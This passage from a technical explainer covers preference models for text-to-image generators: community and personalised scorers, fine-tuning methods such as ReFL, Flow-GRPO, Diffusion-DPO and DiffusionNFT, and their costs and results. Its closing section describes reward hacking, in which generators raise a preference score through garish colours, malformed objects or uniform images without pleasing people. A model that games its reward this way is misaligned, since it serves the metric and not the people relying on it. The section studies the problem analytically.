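A developer could also change who answers. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports on work with three disability organisations. One represents people with vision impairments in Kenya, another people of short stature in Kenya, and the third people with dwarfism in the United States. The researchers, from Microsoft, Canva and two American universities, built a separate scorer for each:

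1. The organisation chose 400 photographs that showed its members as they wish to appear, and described what mattered in each.
2. The researchers took 100 of these descriptions and had three generators make an image from each, which gave 300 images.
3. A lead chosen by the organisation rated every image from 1 to 5 for how well it represented the community. One organisation supplied fewer ratings than planned.
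4. The researchers fine-tuned Phi-4-Multimodal, a small vision-language model, to predict the ratings.
5. For the test, they wrote 40 new prompts per community, such as "A blind person cooking", and the same leads rated 90 to 120 new images.

The table gives Kendall's tau between each metric's scores and the lead's ratings on the new images, where 0 means no relation:

| Metric | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
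|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 before fine-tuning | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Although HPSv2 is based on many human choices, its scores revealed almost nothing about what these leads wanted. A few hundred ratings from the right person were more informative. But the Community Scorers' advantage over LLaVAScore, which uses a vision-language model to rate how well an image matches its prompt, was not statistically significant in any of the three communities after correction for multiple tests. Even a score of 0.50 is far from perfect agreement.

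The scorers were more convincing as filters. Before fine-tuning, Phi-4 let through 95 to 100 per cent of the images that the leads had rated 1 or 2. The Community Scorers let through only 20 to 50 per cent of these, while keeping 69 to 90 per cent of the images rated 4 or 5. The researchers had removed the most offensive images before the leads saw any, so nobody knows how the scorers would handle those.

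The researchers had first tried pairwise comparison, but the leads found it unworkable. One picture might show a disabled adult as a child, while the other left out the disability. The leads considered both equally bad and could not consistently choose between them. A single picture could also combine a convincing local market with a badly drawn assistive device. Scoring each aspect separately didn't work either, because the leads couldn't judge representation apart from image quality when the quality was poor. They preferred one overall rating. For example, the lead for the Kenyan organisation of people with vision impairments would rate an image highly if it showed a blind student with her hands on a braille machine, among sighted classmates in a recognisably Kenyan classroom, even if the machine was slightly wrong.

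The reliance on one rater per community is harder to defend. The researchers argue that the lead speaks with the community's authority. The organisation for people with vision impairments, which represents more than 3,000 learners, held a workshop with 16 people and consulted over 50 more during school visits before its lead rated anything. This gives the lead a better mandate than most annotators have, but it is a mandate to report what the members agreed on. The scorer was trained and tested on the same person's ratings, so the test shows how well a model can imitate the lead. To learn whether the scorer represents the community, the researchers would need ratings from other members.

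One lead was not entirely consistent either. They rated some images again six months later, and the two rounds agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.54, a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The Community Scorer's agreement with the same lead was 0.24. After looking at examples, the researchers concluded that the lead had mostly become stricter, noticing errors they had missed before, such as a blindfold. If so, the scorer was trained on the less careful ratings.

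### A score for each person

Within any community, people still differ. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, went further and fitted separate preferences for 631 people who had voted in the Pick-a-Pic app. Their method, PAT, begins with 512 visual attributes, such as art styles and moods, which an AI model marked as present or absent in 50,000 images. A neural network compressed these into 50 dimensions, and a shared scorer learned to give any image a value on each. A person's reward is then a weighted sum:

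$$r_u=\sum_{k=1}^{50}\lambda_{u,k}\,s_k,\qquad \lambda_u=G+b_u$$

Here $s_k$ is the image's value on dimension $k$, and $\lambda_{u,k}$ is how much user $u$ cares about that dimension. PAT fits the weights to the user's past choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. If one dimension were vividness, and the vivid mug's value were one point higher, a weight of 2.20 would predict that the user picks that mug 90 per cent of the time, and a weight of −2.20 would predict 10 per cent. Different weights could therefore represent both groups in the opening example.

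Each person's weights consist of a shared part $G$ and a personal deviation $b_u$. Training penalises large deviations, so the weights for someone with few recorded choices stay close to $G$.

Three studies compare personal scores with shared ones. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, collected about 70,000 ratings from some 200 people for a dataset called PAMELA, and trained a model on each person's ratings and demographic details. Lee, Heo and Lee (2025), in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, present PIGReward, a vision-language model that reads a few of a user's past choices, works out what that user seems to care about and judges new images accordingly. It needs no training for each user. The table shows how often each method predicted which image a person preferred (PASTA and PIP are two more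 datasets with records for individual users):

| Method and test | Shared score (%) | Personal score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PAT, Pick-a-Pic users | 69.5 | 77.1 |
| PAMELA, new users | 64.3 | 66.3 |
| PIGReward, Pick-a-Pic users | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| PIGReward, PASTA users | 69.9 | 75.4 |
| PIGReward, PIP users | 51.7 | 77.8 |
| PIGReward, own benchmark | 67.9 | 84.9 |

PAT offers the cleanest comparison because its shared score comes from the same model, with one set of weights for everybody. Personal weights improved on that score by 5.5 to 7.9 points, depending on how many choices each user had supplied. But the PIGReward paper says that Pick-a-Pic lacks distinct variation between users, so a gain of that size is a little surprising. One possible explanation is that the app kept the winning image on screen and replaced only the loser. If one comparison with an image was in the training data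 and another was in the test data, the personal weights could have partly learned that image instead of the person's taste.

PIGReward's two largest gains, 26 points on PIP and 17 on its own benchmark, probably overstate the usual benefit. PIP doesn't record which images people disliked, so a correct answer there may not reflect a real choice between two pictures. PIGReward's own benchmark excludes prompts whose images seemed unlikely to divide people, and the published percentages suggest it had only 53 comparisons. PAMELA's two-point gain is over HPSv3, which was not trained on PAMELA's ratings, so even that gain may partly come from better-matched training data.

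A shared score does well wherever people agree, so averages over all pairs hide performance on the pairs they disagree about, which matter most here. Maerten and colleagues also tested their personalised model on only those pairs, where any shared score should be right about half the time. Their model got 61.4 per cent right for users it had trained on and 55.2 per cent for new users, who had each supplied 15 ratings. Both results are better than guessing, but the model still got many individual preferences wrong.

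They then used the model to improve prompts for six of the people in the dataset, who compared the resulting images without knowing how they were made. On an Elo scale, images optimised for the person judging scored 1065, images optimised for someone else scored 1038 and the original images scored 1016. By the Elo formula, a person would prefer an image optimised for them over the original about 57 per cent of the time, and an image optimised for someone else over the original about 53 per cent of the time. So roughly half of the improvement did not depend on personal taste.

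### One score or many?

That last result is a good argument for a single shared score. People like many of the same things in pictures. In the opening example, a generator that must return one mug and knows nothing about the user should also choose the vivid one, because it pleases 58 per cent of viewers and the muted one only 42. A perfect personal score would raise the share of viewers pleased from 58 to 90 per cent. Apart from PIGReward's results on PIP and on its own benchmark, the average gains in the table are between 2 and 8 points. If those are typical, either real tastes overlap far more than in the example or the models have not yet learned to distinguish them. A shared score also works for someone who has never rated a picture.

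A generator can serve both groups without any information about them if it returns several images, some vivid and some muted. This works only if the generator can still make both kinds, and fine-tuning on a preference score tends to reduce variety.

Community scores are meant to account for people who are affected by a picture but didn't ask for it. The colour of a mug matters mainly to the person who requested the picture, but a picture of a blind student also affects blind students, who may never see the prompt, because it can shape what other people believe about them. A pooled vote gives them very little weight because there are few of them, and a personal score gives them none unless they happen to be the user. A scorer built on the community's own judgement takes their views into account, but it takes months of work, for which the researchers paid the organisations. Someone also has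 to decide where one community ends and the next begins, and a classroom picture could easily include members of several.

For personal scores, the best argument is that taste has no right answer for a majority to find. If somebody likes muted colours, other people's votes are no reason to give her vivid ones. The costs are mostly practical, but they aren't small:

- **Data.** PAMELA's raters judged about 365 images each, and most of PAT's users had supplied more than 60 comparisons for training. PIGReward worked from 15 or fewer, though on a small test.
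- **Privacy.** PAMELA's model uses details such as age, gender and education. Bai, Hu and colleagues warn that a user's history, and even the fitted weights, may reveal sensitive information.
- **Prejudice.** They also warn that personalised generation may reinforce biased preferences. If a user regularly picks White doctors over Black ones, a personal score will learn to supply them. A shared score can carry the same bias, as HPSv2 appears to, but auditors can find it there once and for everyone. Nobody is likely to audit a million private scores.

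Communities and individuals can disagree about the same picture. For example, a user may like an image of disability that a disability organisation rejects. A developer who offers both individual and community scores has to decide which takes priority.

Some shared scores don't favour the qualities a prompt asks for, so someone who likes muted colours can't always rely on typing "muted colours" to make the score favour the muted mug. Guo and colleagues had an AI model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for unpopular qualities, such as poor lighting or a gloomy mood. Generators made one image from each version of a caption, and the researchers tested whether preference models could pick the image that fitted the rewritten prompt. HPSv3 was right only 38 per cent of the time and HPSv2.1 57 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for CLIP, which isn't trained on preferences. Another AI model supplied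 the correct answers, but its ratings agreed well with people's.

The same fault can override a prompt during generation. Mannering and colleagues asked a generator for "a photo of an unattractive face" and then adjusted the noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. The faces' average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a classifier's scale from 0 to 1.

PickScore, however, got 85 per cent right in the test with rewritten captions, so a model can be trained on human votes and still follow an unusual request. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general taste by default, as long as users can override it by asking for something else. Their reply to people who defend majority taste as a practical choice is that some generators, such as Google's Nano Banana, already produce both conventional beauty and deliberate ugliness on request. That is a fair answer when the user has said what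 she wants, but the prompt for the mug doesn't mention colour, so the generator has to choose for her.

Prompts also can't express tastes that people struggle to put into words. Bai, Hu and colleagues tested this by having an AI model write a description of each user's taste and adding it to the prompt. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, chose the resulting images over those from the plain prompt 55.7 per cent of the time. When PAT's fitted weights steered the generator instead, the figure was 63.0 per cent. GPT-5.5 based its choices on its own written summary of each user's past choices, and the users never saw the images.

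## How does a preference model change what the generator produces?

The simplest method leaves the generator unchanged. It generates several images for a prompt, scores them with the preference model and keeps the best one. Other methods change the generator's weights so that a user needs fewer attempts to get a good image. They differ mainly in how they use the preference model's scores, or the human choices behind those scores, to update the weights.

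### Keeping the best of several images

The simplest method is best-of-n selection, in which the generator produces n images and the preference model selects the one it scores highest. Suppose a generator draws the shop owner's mug on a plain background one time in ten and on a café table the rest of the time. A batch of sixteen images will include at least one plain background 81 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), but the preference model still has to score a plain-background image above the attractive café scenes. Selection also can't produce a feature the generator never draws, such as a square handle.

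Xu and colleagues tested selection in 2023 on prompts that had 9, 25 or 64 images each. Several scorers picked their top three images for each prompt, and three annotators ranked the picks. ImageReward's picks beat random ones 77.1 per cent of the time, the aesthetic predictor's 69.8 per cent and CLIP's 69.3 per cent. ImageReward predicts only about 65 per cent of single choices. Its win rate here is higher because the best of 64 images usually differs from a random one by more than two random images differ from each other, so some of the scorer's small errors don't change the result.

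The drawback is that every request requires generating all 64 images. A developer can instead do the extra work once, by fine-tuning the generator on the images that scored well. Black and colleagues describe two versions. One trains only on images that score above a threshold. The other trains on all of them but multiplies each image's loss by a weight proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward affects the weight. With $\beta$ at 1, an image that scores two points higher counts about seven times as much.

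Both versions reuse the ordinary noise-prediction loss, which makes them easy to run. But Black and colleagues object that this loss only approximates likelihood, so weighting it only roughly optimizes the reward. Repeated rounds of training can also make results worse. Xu and colleagues tried RAFT, which repeatedly generates images and trains on the best ones. People preferred its images to the original generator's 49.9 per cent of the time after one round and only 21.0 per cent after three. Xu and colleagues blame overfitting, though they were comparing RAFT with their own method.

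### Sending the gradient through the score

That method, Reward Feedback Learning or ReFL, uses the fact that a preference model is itself a neural network. A program can calculate how the score would change if any pixel changed slightly, and then trace those changes back to the generator's weights. The generator therefore learns in which direction to change an image as well as how good the image was. The loss has two parts:

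$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\phi\big(r(x_0',c)\big)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$$

Here $x_0'$ is the generator's image for the prompt $c$, and $\phi$ turns a high score into a low loss. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$ is the noise-prediction loss on real captioned images, which Xu and colleagues kept to stop the generator from quickly overfitting to the score. They set $\lambda$ to 0.001. For a generator that takes 40 denoising steps, one round goes like this:

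1. Start from pure noise and denoise to a random point in the last ten steps, without storing what a gradient calculation would need.
2. Take one more step, this time storing it.
3. Jump from there straight to a prediction of the finished image.
4. Score the prediction with ImageReward and adjust the weights that produced the stored step.

Xu and colleagues based the late starting point on an experiment in which they predicted the finished image after each of the 40 steps and scored the predictions. Up to step 15, all the predictions scored badly. Between steps 15 and 30, some good images began to stand out, and after step 30 the scores separated good images from bad fairly reliably. An earlier update would therefore rely on a score that poorly predicts the quality of the final image.

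Always using the last step doesn't work either. Xu and colleagues found that it made training very unstable and gave bad results, so they chose the step at random. One likely reason is that the last step can change only fine detail, so the generator has few other ways to improve a picture.

To test ReFL, annotators ranked images for 466 prompts from real users. Images from the model fine-tuned with ReFL beat those from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 58.8 per cent of comparisons. The result is now historical, because that generator was far weaker than current ones.

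### Treating denoising as a series of decisions

Many rewards have no usable gradient. GenEval's object count, for example, jumps from one mug to two. Reinforcement learning can still use such a reward because it needs only the images' scores. But to make high-scoring images more probable, it has to work with their probabilities, which are hard to calculate for a diffusion model.

Black and colleagues got around this with denoising diffusion policy optimization, or DDPO, which treats each denoising step as a separate decision. The network receives a noisy image, the noise level and the prompt, and the decision is the slightly cleaner image that comes next. Because the sampler adds a little fresh noise at each step, that next image follows a bell curve centred on the network's prediction. The probability of a single step is then simple to calculate. Training goes as follows:

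1. Generate a batch of images and save every intermediate stage.
2. Score the finished images.
3. For each saved step, adjust the weights to make that step more probable, in proportion to the finished image's reward.
4. Generate new images with the changed weights, and repeat.

As a formula, the direction in which the weights move is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\Big]$$

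where $J$ is the average reward and $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$ is the probability of the step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$. To make a step more probable, training moves the centre of the bell curve towards the place where the step landed. If random noise happened to push a mug picture towards an empty background, and the picture scored well, the network learns to head that way without the luck.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, brought this approach to flow-matching models, along with a different way of using the reward. Scores for different prompts aren't comparable, since a Bradley–Terry preference model never learns to compare them. Flow-GRPO therefore generates a group of images for each prompt and compares each one only with the rest of its group:

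$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four pictures of the mug score 1.6, 1.2, 1.2 and 0.8. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.28. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the pictures' relative rewards, or advantages, which are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the steps that produced the first picture more probable and those that produced the last less probable, while the two average pictures have no effect. Scores a hundred times closer together would give the same advantages, a weakness that some later methods try to fix.

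For each step, Flow-GRPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho\hat A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the step's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the image. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the generator. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, training gains nothing more from a good step once it has become 20 per cent more probable. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) notes that $\rho$ is always 1 if the developer generates new images after every update, so clipping then does nothing. It matters when a developer saves money by making several updates from one batch.

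Flow-matching models normally add no noise while sampling, so the same starting noise always leads to the same image, and each step has a single possible result instead of a bell curve of them. Liu and colleagues replaced the sampler with one that adds noise but gives the same distribution of images at every noise level. The amount of added noise had to be moderate, because with too little the images generated in training varied little and the reward rose slowly, and with too much the images were ruined and training failed.

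On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score from 63 to 95 per cent when GenEval was the reward. When the reward was correct lettering, lettering accuracy rose from 59 to 92 per cent. The improvement extended beyond the training prompts. After training on prompts for two to four objects, the generator drew five or six objects correctly 48 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent before. These are all automated measurements, and GenEval has the faults described earlier.

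One weakness of the method is that it gives every step in generating an image the same credit. If the early steps gave a mug a good shape and the late ones spoiled the glaze, training still rewards or punishes them all equally. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* is one attempt to divide the credit more sensibly.

### The penalty for drift

A generator that follows a reward without restraint can lose abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Most methods therefore include a penalty for moving away from the base model. The objective becomes

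$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,c)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's distribution of images. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. In Flow-GRPO it reduces to the squared difference between the velocities that the two networks predict, multiplied by a known factor. A program can calculate this easily, but it has to run the base model alongside the one in training.

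The best possible solution to this objective has a simple form:

$$p^*(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}$$

Suppose the base model draws the mug on a plain background 10 per cent of the time, and the plain pictures score one point higher than the café scenes. With $\beta$ at 1, the odds of a plain background rise by a factor of $e$, and the ideal generator draws one 23 per cent of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the odds rise by a factor of $e^4$, and it draws one 86 per cent of the time. A weaker penalty lets the reward change the generator's output more. But an image that the base model never produces still has a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

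Liu and colleagues trained with and without the penalty on three rewards. DeQA in the table is an automated measure of image quality:

| Reward | Penalty | Reward reached | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval (base 0.63) | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Lettering (base 0.59) | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
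| Lettering | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore (base 21.72) | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

For GenEval and lettering, the penalty preserved image quality and barely reduced the reward. For PickScore, it kept the generator from converging on a single style, where different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. The quality scores in the table don't show this benefit. Liu and colleagues suspect that PickScore overlaps with the quality measures, so training on it raised them too.

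Training took longer with the penalty. Liu and colleagues report that it did not remove every case of reward hacking, and that using it isn't equivalent to stopping training early. The penalty also discourages changes that people would welcome, because it applies to departures from the base model's faults as well as its strengths. If the base model almost never draws square handles, a strong penalty will tend to keep them rare.

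### Learning from pairs without a separate score

Diffusion-DPO removes the preference model altogether and trains the generator directly on people's choices. It adapts Direct Preference Optimization, a method from language models. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) sets out the derivation, which starts from the ideal solution above. Solving that equation for the reward gives

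$$r(x,c)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\text{a term that depends only on } c$$

Any generator therefore implies a reward, which is high for images that the generator makes more often than the base model does. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term, which is the same for both images, cancels. The resulting formula gives the probability of the human choice using only the generator and the base model, without a separate preference model.

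The probability of a whole image is still hard to calculate. Diffusion-DPO replaces it with an upper bound on the loss that needs only one random noise level at a time, and approximates the probabilities with noise-prediction errors. Chen and colleagues, who used it for their photograph pairs, give the loss in full. With $w$ for the winning image and $l$ for the losing one, it is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\big[(E_\theta^{w}-E_{\text{ref}}^{w})-(E_\theta^{l}-E_{\text{ref}}^{l})\big]\Big)$$

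The terms have the following meanings:

- $E_\theta^{w}$ is the generator's squared error when it predicts the noise that the program has mixed into the winning image.
- $E_{\text{ref}}^{w}$ is the base model's error on the same mixture. The difference shows whether training has made the generator better or worse at reconstructing the winner.
- $E_\theta^{l}$ and $E_{\text{ref}}^{l}$ are the same errors for the losing image.
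- $T$ is the number of denoising steps, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss holds the generator to the base model.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the result into a probability that a person would choose the winner.

At the start of training, the generator and the base model are identical, so the bracket is zero, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the generator's error on the winner then falls from 0.22 to 0.20 while its error on the loser rises from 0.24 to 0.25. The bracket becomes −0.03. With $\beta T$ at 50, the probability rises to 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.20.

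The loss can also fall when the generator gets worse at both images, as long as the error on the loser rises more. If the error on the winner rose by 0.01 and the error on the loser rose by 0.04, the bracket would again be −0.03 and the loss would be just as low.

A generator can learn more from a comparison between two images than from an example to copy. *InPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of Diffusion-DPO, reports that plain fine-tuning on the winning images in Pick-a-Pic made Stable Diffusion XL much worse, because its own images were already better than the dataset's. Diffusion-DPO improved it using the same dataset. Copying the winners pulls the generator towards their quality, whereas pairs can show which changes people like even if both images are poor. But pairs don't always help, and Bansal and colleagues got no improvement from their original human pairs.

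Preference datasets usually contain only finished images, so Diffusion-DPO mixes in new random noise to imitate the intermediate stages of generation. In *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that this imitation may not match the real stages, which came from one particular starting noise. They store that noise with each image and draw a straight line between the two, which approximates the real stages well for the kind of flow-matching model they use. To do this they had to generate new pairs, and they chose the winners with HPSv2.1 instead of people, so their method relies on a preference model, which Diffusion-DPO was meant to avoid.

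### Weighting the ordinary training loss

*DiffusionNFT* (2025) introduces a method that uses a reward but doesn't need the probability of each step. It applies the pretraining procedure to the generator's own images, and the reward determines whether the network's prediction moves towards the correct velocity for an image or away from it.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, the 2026 study from the company behind the Arena leaderboard, uses DiffusionNFT with this weight for each image:

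$$w=\frac12\operatorname{clip}\Big(\frac{A}{5},-1,1\Big)+\frac12$$

The relative reward $A$ is the image's reward minus the average for its prompt, divided by the standard deviation over the whole batch. $A$ is limited to between −5 and 5, and the image's weight is $A/10 + 0.5$, which keeps it between 0 and 1. An average image has $A=0$ and gets a weight of 0.5, while one with a relative reward of 2 gets 0.7 and one with −1 gets 0.4. Because the standard deviation comes from the whole batch, images for the same prompt with nearly equal rewards get weights close to 0.5, whereas Flow-GRPO would magnify the small differences between them.

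With the settings in that study, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=w\,\lVert v_\theta-v\rVert^2+(1-w)\,\lVert(2v_{\text{old}}-v_\theta)-v\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the correct velocity for the image, $v_\theta$ the network's current prediction and $v_{\text{old}}$ the prediction of the weights that generated the image. The first term is the ordinary flow-matching loss. The expression $2v_{\text{old}}-v_\theta$ in the second term is a mirror image of the current prediction, on the opposite side of the old one. Bringing the mirror image closer to $v$ pushes the prediction itself away.

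Multiplying out the squares shows where the two terms balance. For one image taken alone, the loss is lowest at

$$v_\theta=v_{\text{old}}+(2w-1)(v-v_{\text{old}})$$

With a weight of 0.7, the network should move 40 per cent of the way from its old prediction towards the image. With 0.4, it should move 20 per cent of that distance in the opposite direction, and with 0.5 it should stay where it was. DiffusionNFT therefore learns from both good and bad images. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026), which extends the method to another type of generator, contrasts this with fine-tuning on selected images, which discards the bad ones.

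The method needs only the finished images, so a developer can generate them with any sampler and doesn't have to save the intermediate stages. *DiffusionNFT* reports up to 25 times the efficiency of Flow-GRPO, a best-case figure from the method's own developers. The loss also keeps the generator close to $v_{\text{old}}$, but the old weights are updated during training, so this slows the generator's drift without limiting the total. The Arena researchers therefore added a small penalty for distance from the base model.

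### What the methods need

| Method | Score | Images | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Any | Fresh, for every request | Many images per request |
| ReFL | Differentiable | Fresh | Memory for gradients through scorer and generator |
| DDPO, Flow-GRPO | Any | Fresh, with every step saved | Generating, then training on each step |
| Diffusion-DPO | None | Stored pairs | Collecting human choices |
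| DiffusionNFT | Any | Fresh, finished images only | Generating and scoring |

If the score comes from a preference model, every method in the table depends on human choices, because the preference model was trained on them. Of these methods, only Diffusion-DPO uses human choices directly.

Lai and colleagues note that reinforcement learning needs new images after each update and several large models running together, and that it can be unstable. Diffusion-DPO needs only the generator and a frozen copy, but it requires a lot of data. According to *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024), the released Diffusion-DPO models were trained on more than 800,000 pairs. Stored pairs also show only the mistakes of the generators that made them. If a new generator tends to draw mugs with two handles and the old ones didn't,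 no stored pair will correct it. New images from that generator would show the fault, but the scorer would still have to detect it.

### The cost of making images to score

Generating new images for training is slow even on a small scale. *SPROUT* (Hu, Mehra and Mussmann, 2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with GenEval as the reward, using DGPO, which applies a loss like Diffusion-DPO's to groups of new images. Each iteration made 24 images for each of 8 prompts and took about ten minutes on one older graphics card. Generating and scoring the images took 56 per cent of that time, and updating the weights took most of the rest. A run of 100 iterations generated 19,200 images in about 17 hours and raised the GenEval score from 0.43 to 0.47.

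The Arena study worked on a larger scale. Each round generated 24 images for each of 48 prompts, so a full run of 150 rounds produced 172,800 images. The study used 32 graphics processors for FLUX.2 [dev], a generator with 32 billion parameters, and 64 for Ideogram 4. Part of the reward came from a vision-language judge that answered yes-or-no questions. Questions about faithfulness alone averaged 18 per prompt, so one run could require about three million answers.

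These numbers make fine-tuning look compute-intensive, but best-of-64 selection would generate 172,800 images in 2,700 requests, which a popular generator could receive in minutes. For the shop owner, who wants one good picture of a mug, selection takes much less compute.

Developers save money by training on images generated in fewer denoising steps or at lower resolution. Liu and colleagues cut the number of steps during training from 40 to 10 and reached the same reward more than four times as fast. Cutting to 5 steps brought no consistent further gain. The Arena researchers generated training images in 10 steps at 512 by 512 pixels, although the finished FLUX.2 model uses 50 steps at 1024 by 1024. The scorer therefore rates cruder images than users will see, and training may do less to improve fine detail.

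Choosing prompts carefully can also reduce the computation needed for training. If all 24 images for a prompt get the same reward, none has an advantage over the others, and the generator learns nothing from them. Hu and colleagues trained a small model to predict, from the text alone, which prompts would lead to large updates. With these predictions, their generator matched the final score from randomly chosen prompts in 44 per cent of the iterations, though the prediction added 5 to 7 per cent to the time of each iteration. With larger batches or longer runs, the improvement over random prompts on GenEval was no longer statistically clear. *OP-GRPO* (2026) tries to reduce the computation Flow-GRPO needs by training on images from earlier versions of the generator, with a correction for the change in weights.

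### Human verdicts and current practice

The best recent evidence that people prefer the results of this kind of training comes from the Arena study, in which visitors to the leaderboard chose between images without knowing which generators had made them. FLUX.2 [dev]'s Arena score rose from 1133 before fine-tuning to 1202 afterwards, each with a margin of error of about 14 points. By the Elo formula, this 69-point gain means people would prefer the new version about 60 per cent of the time. Ideogram 4 started from a higher score and gained only 20 points, which corresponds to 53 per cent.

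The reward for these runs combined a preference model with yes-or-no questions, so the improvement can't be credited to the preference model alone. The preference model was also trained on votes from the same leaderboard, so it probably predicts those voters' preferences well. People with other tastes or purposes might see a smaller improvement.

An older example is *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3. Its developers applied Diffusion-DPO to generators with two and eight billion parameters, training small added matrices instead of the original weights. They concluded that the method worked, based on a study of 128 captions with about three voters per comparison. They also noticed that the pictures were more attractive and had better spelling.

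No single method has replaced the others. Chen and colleagues report that early policy-gradient methods such as DDPO often had trouble as the number of prompts grew, but Flow-GRPO and its successors still use the same idea. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents comparing images within a group as a general method. In 2026, Chen and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues both used Diffusion-DPO and concentrated on finding better pairs rather than designing a new loss. The Arena researchers chose DiffusionNFT for two of the strongest open generators. Methods that use fresh images suit a developer with plenty of computing power and a score to optimize, because the generator can learn from its own mistakes. Somebody with a stored set of human choices and a few graphics cards has more reason to use Diffusion-DPO.

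## What goes wrong when a generator is trained to please a preference model?

A generator can raise its preference score without making pictures that people like better. Researchers call this reward hacking. The usual results are garish colours, malformed objects, or pictures that all look alike. Even a preference model that is accurate on its test images can lead to this, because training makes the generator produce images unlike them.

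### How an accurate score can be a bad target

Suppose people's liking for a picture of a mug depends only on the strength of its colours, $v$, and equals $2v-v^2$, which rises until $v=1$ and then falls. Suppose also that the raters saw only pictures with $v$ between 0 and 0.5, where stronger colour was always better. A preference model that learned the score $1.5v$ from their votes would rank every pair in that range correctly, so it would get 100 per cent on a test with similar pictures. But a generator that pushed $v$ from 0.5 to 3 would raise the model's score from 0.75 to 4.5, while people's liking would fall from 0.75 to −3.

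Real preference models depend on much more than colour, but they have the same weakness. Votes can correct a model's errors only on the kinds of image that people voted on, so errors tend to be largest on other kinds. Training then pushes the generator towards images that the model overrates, because it rewards an undeservedly high score as much as a deserved one. *ROCM* (2025), which fine-tunes a faster relative of diffusion models, likewise traces reward hacking to generators that move far from the base model and produce images unlike those the reward model was trained on.

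Best-of-n selection is safer in this respect, since the base model can already make every candidate, but it still favours images whose scores are too high. If a score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width, on average half of the winning image's lead over the average candidate is error.

In theory, a generator fine-tuned with a drift penalty should also make only images that the base model could already make, because the ideal solution only changes how often each one appears. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* that practical training works differently. It changes the network's weights, and a change that raises an image's score can also move the image outside the set that the base model learned to produce. They suspect that training on pairs adds to the problem, because the loss falls when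 the generator gets worse at reconstructing the losing image, which can push the generator away from realistic images altogether.

They add that such drift is easy to notice when the reward is narrow. If a generator is rewarded only for correct lettering, the rest of the picture may get visibly worse. PickScore rates the whole image, so a picture can gain some of its score by drifting and still look good enough that nobody notices.

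### What different rewards do to the pictures

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared the faults that different rewards produce. They fine-tuned Janus-Pro, which generates an image piece by piece, as a language model generates text, rather than by diffusion. They trained it separately on HPSv2, on the object detector Grounding DINO, and on ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. A fourth run combined HPSv2 with Grounding DINO.

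| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Look of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | HPSv2, aesthetic | Object and prompt checks | Vivid backgrounds, unrealistic saturation |
| Grounding DINO | Its own | Preference, aesthetic, image quality | Simple scenes centred on an object, less variety |
| ORM | Its own | Preference, aesthetic, image quality | Simple scenes centred on an object, less variety |
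| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | Both, more moderately | No clear pattern | Still saturated and unrealistic |

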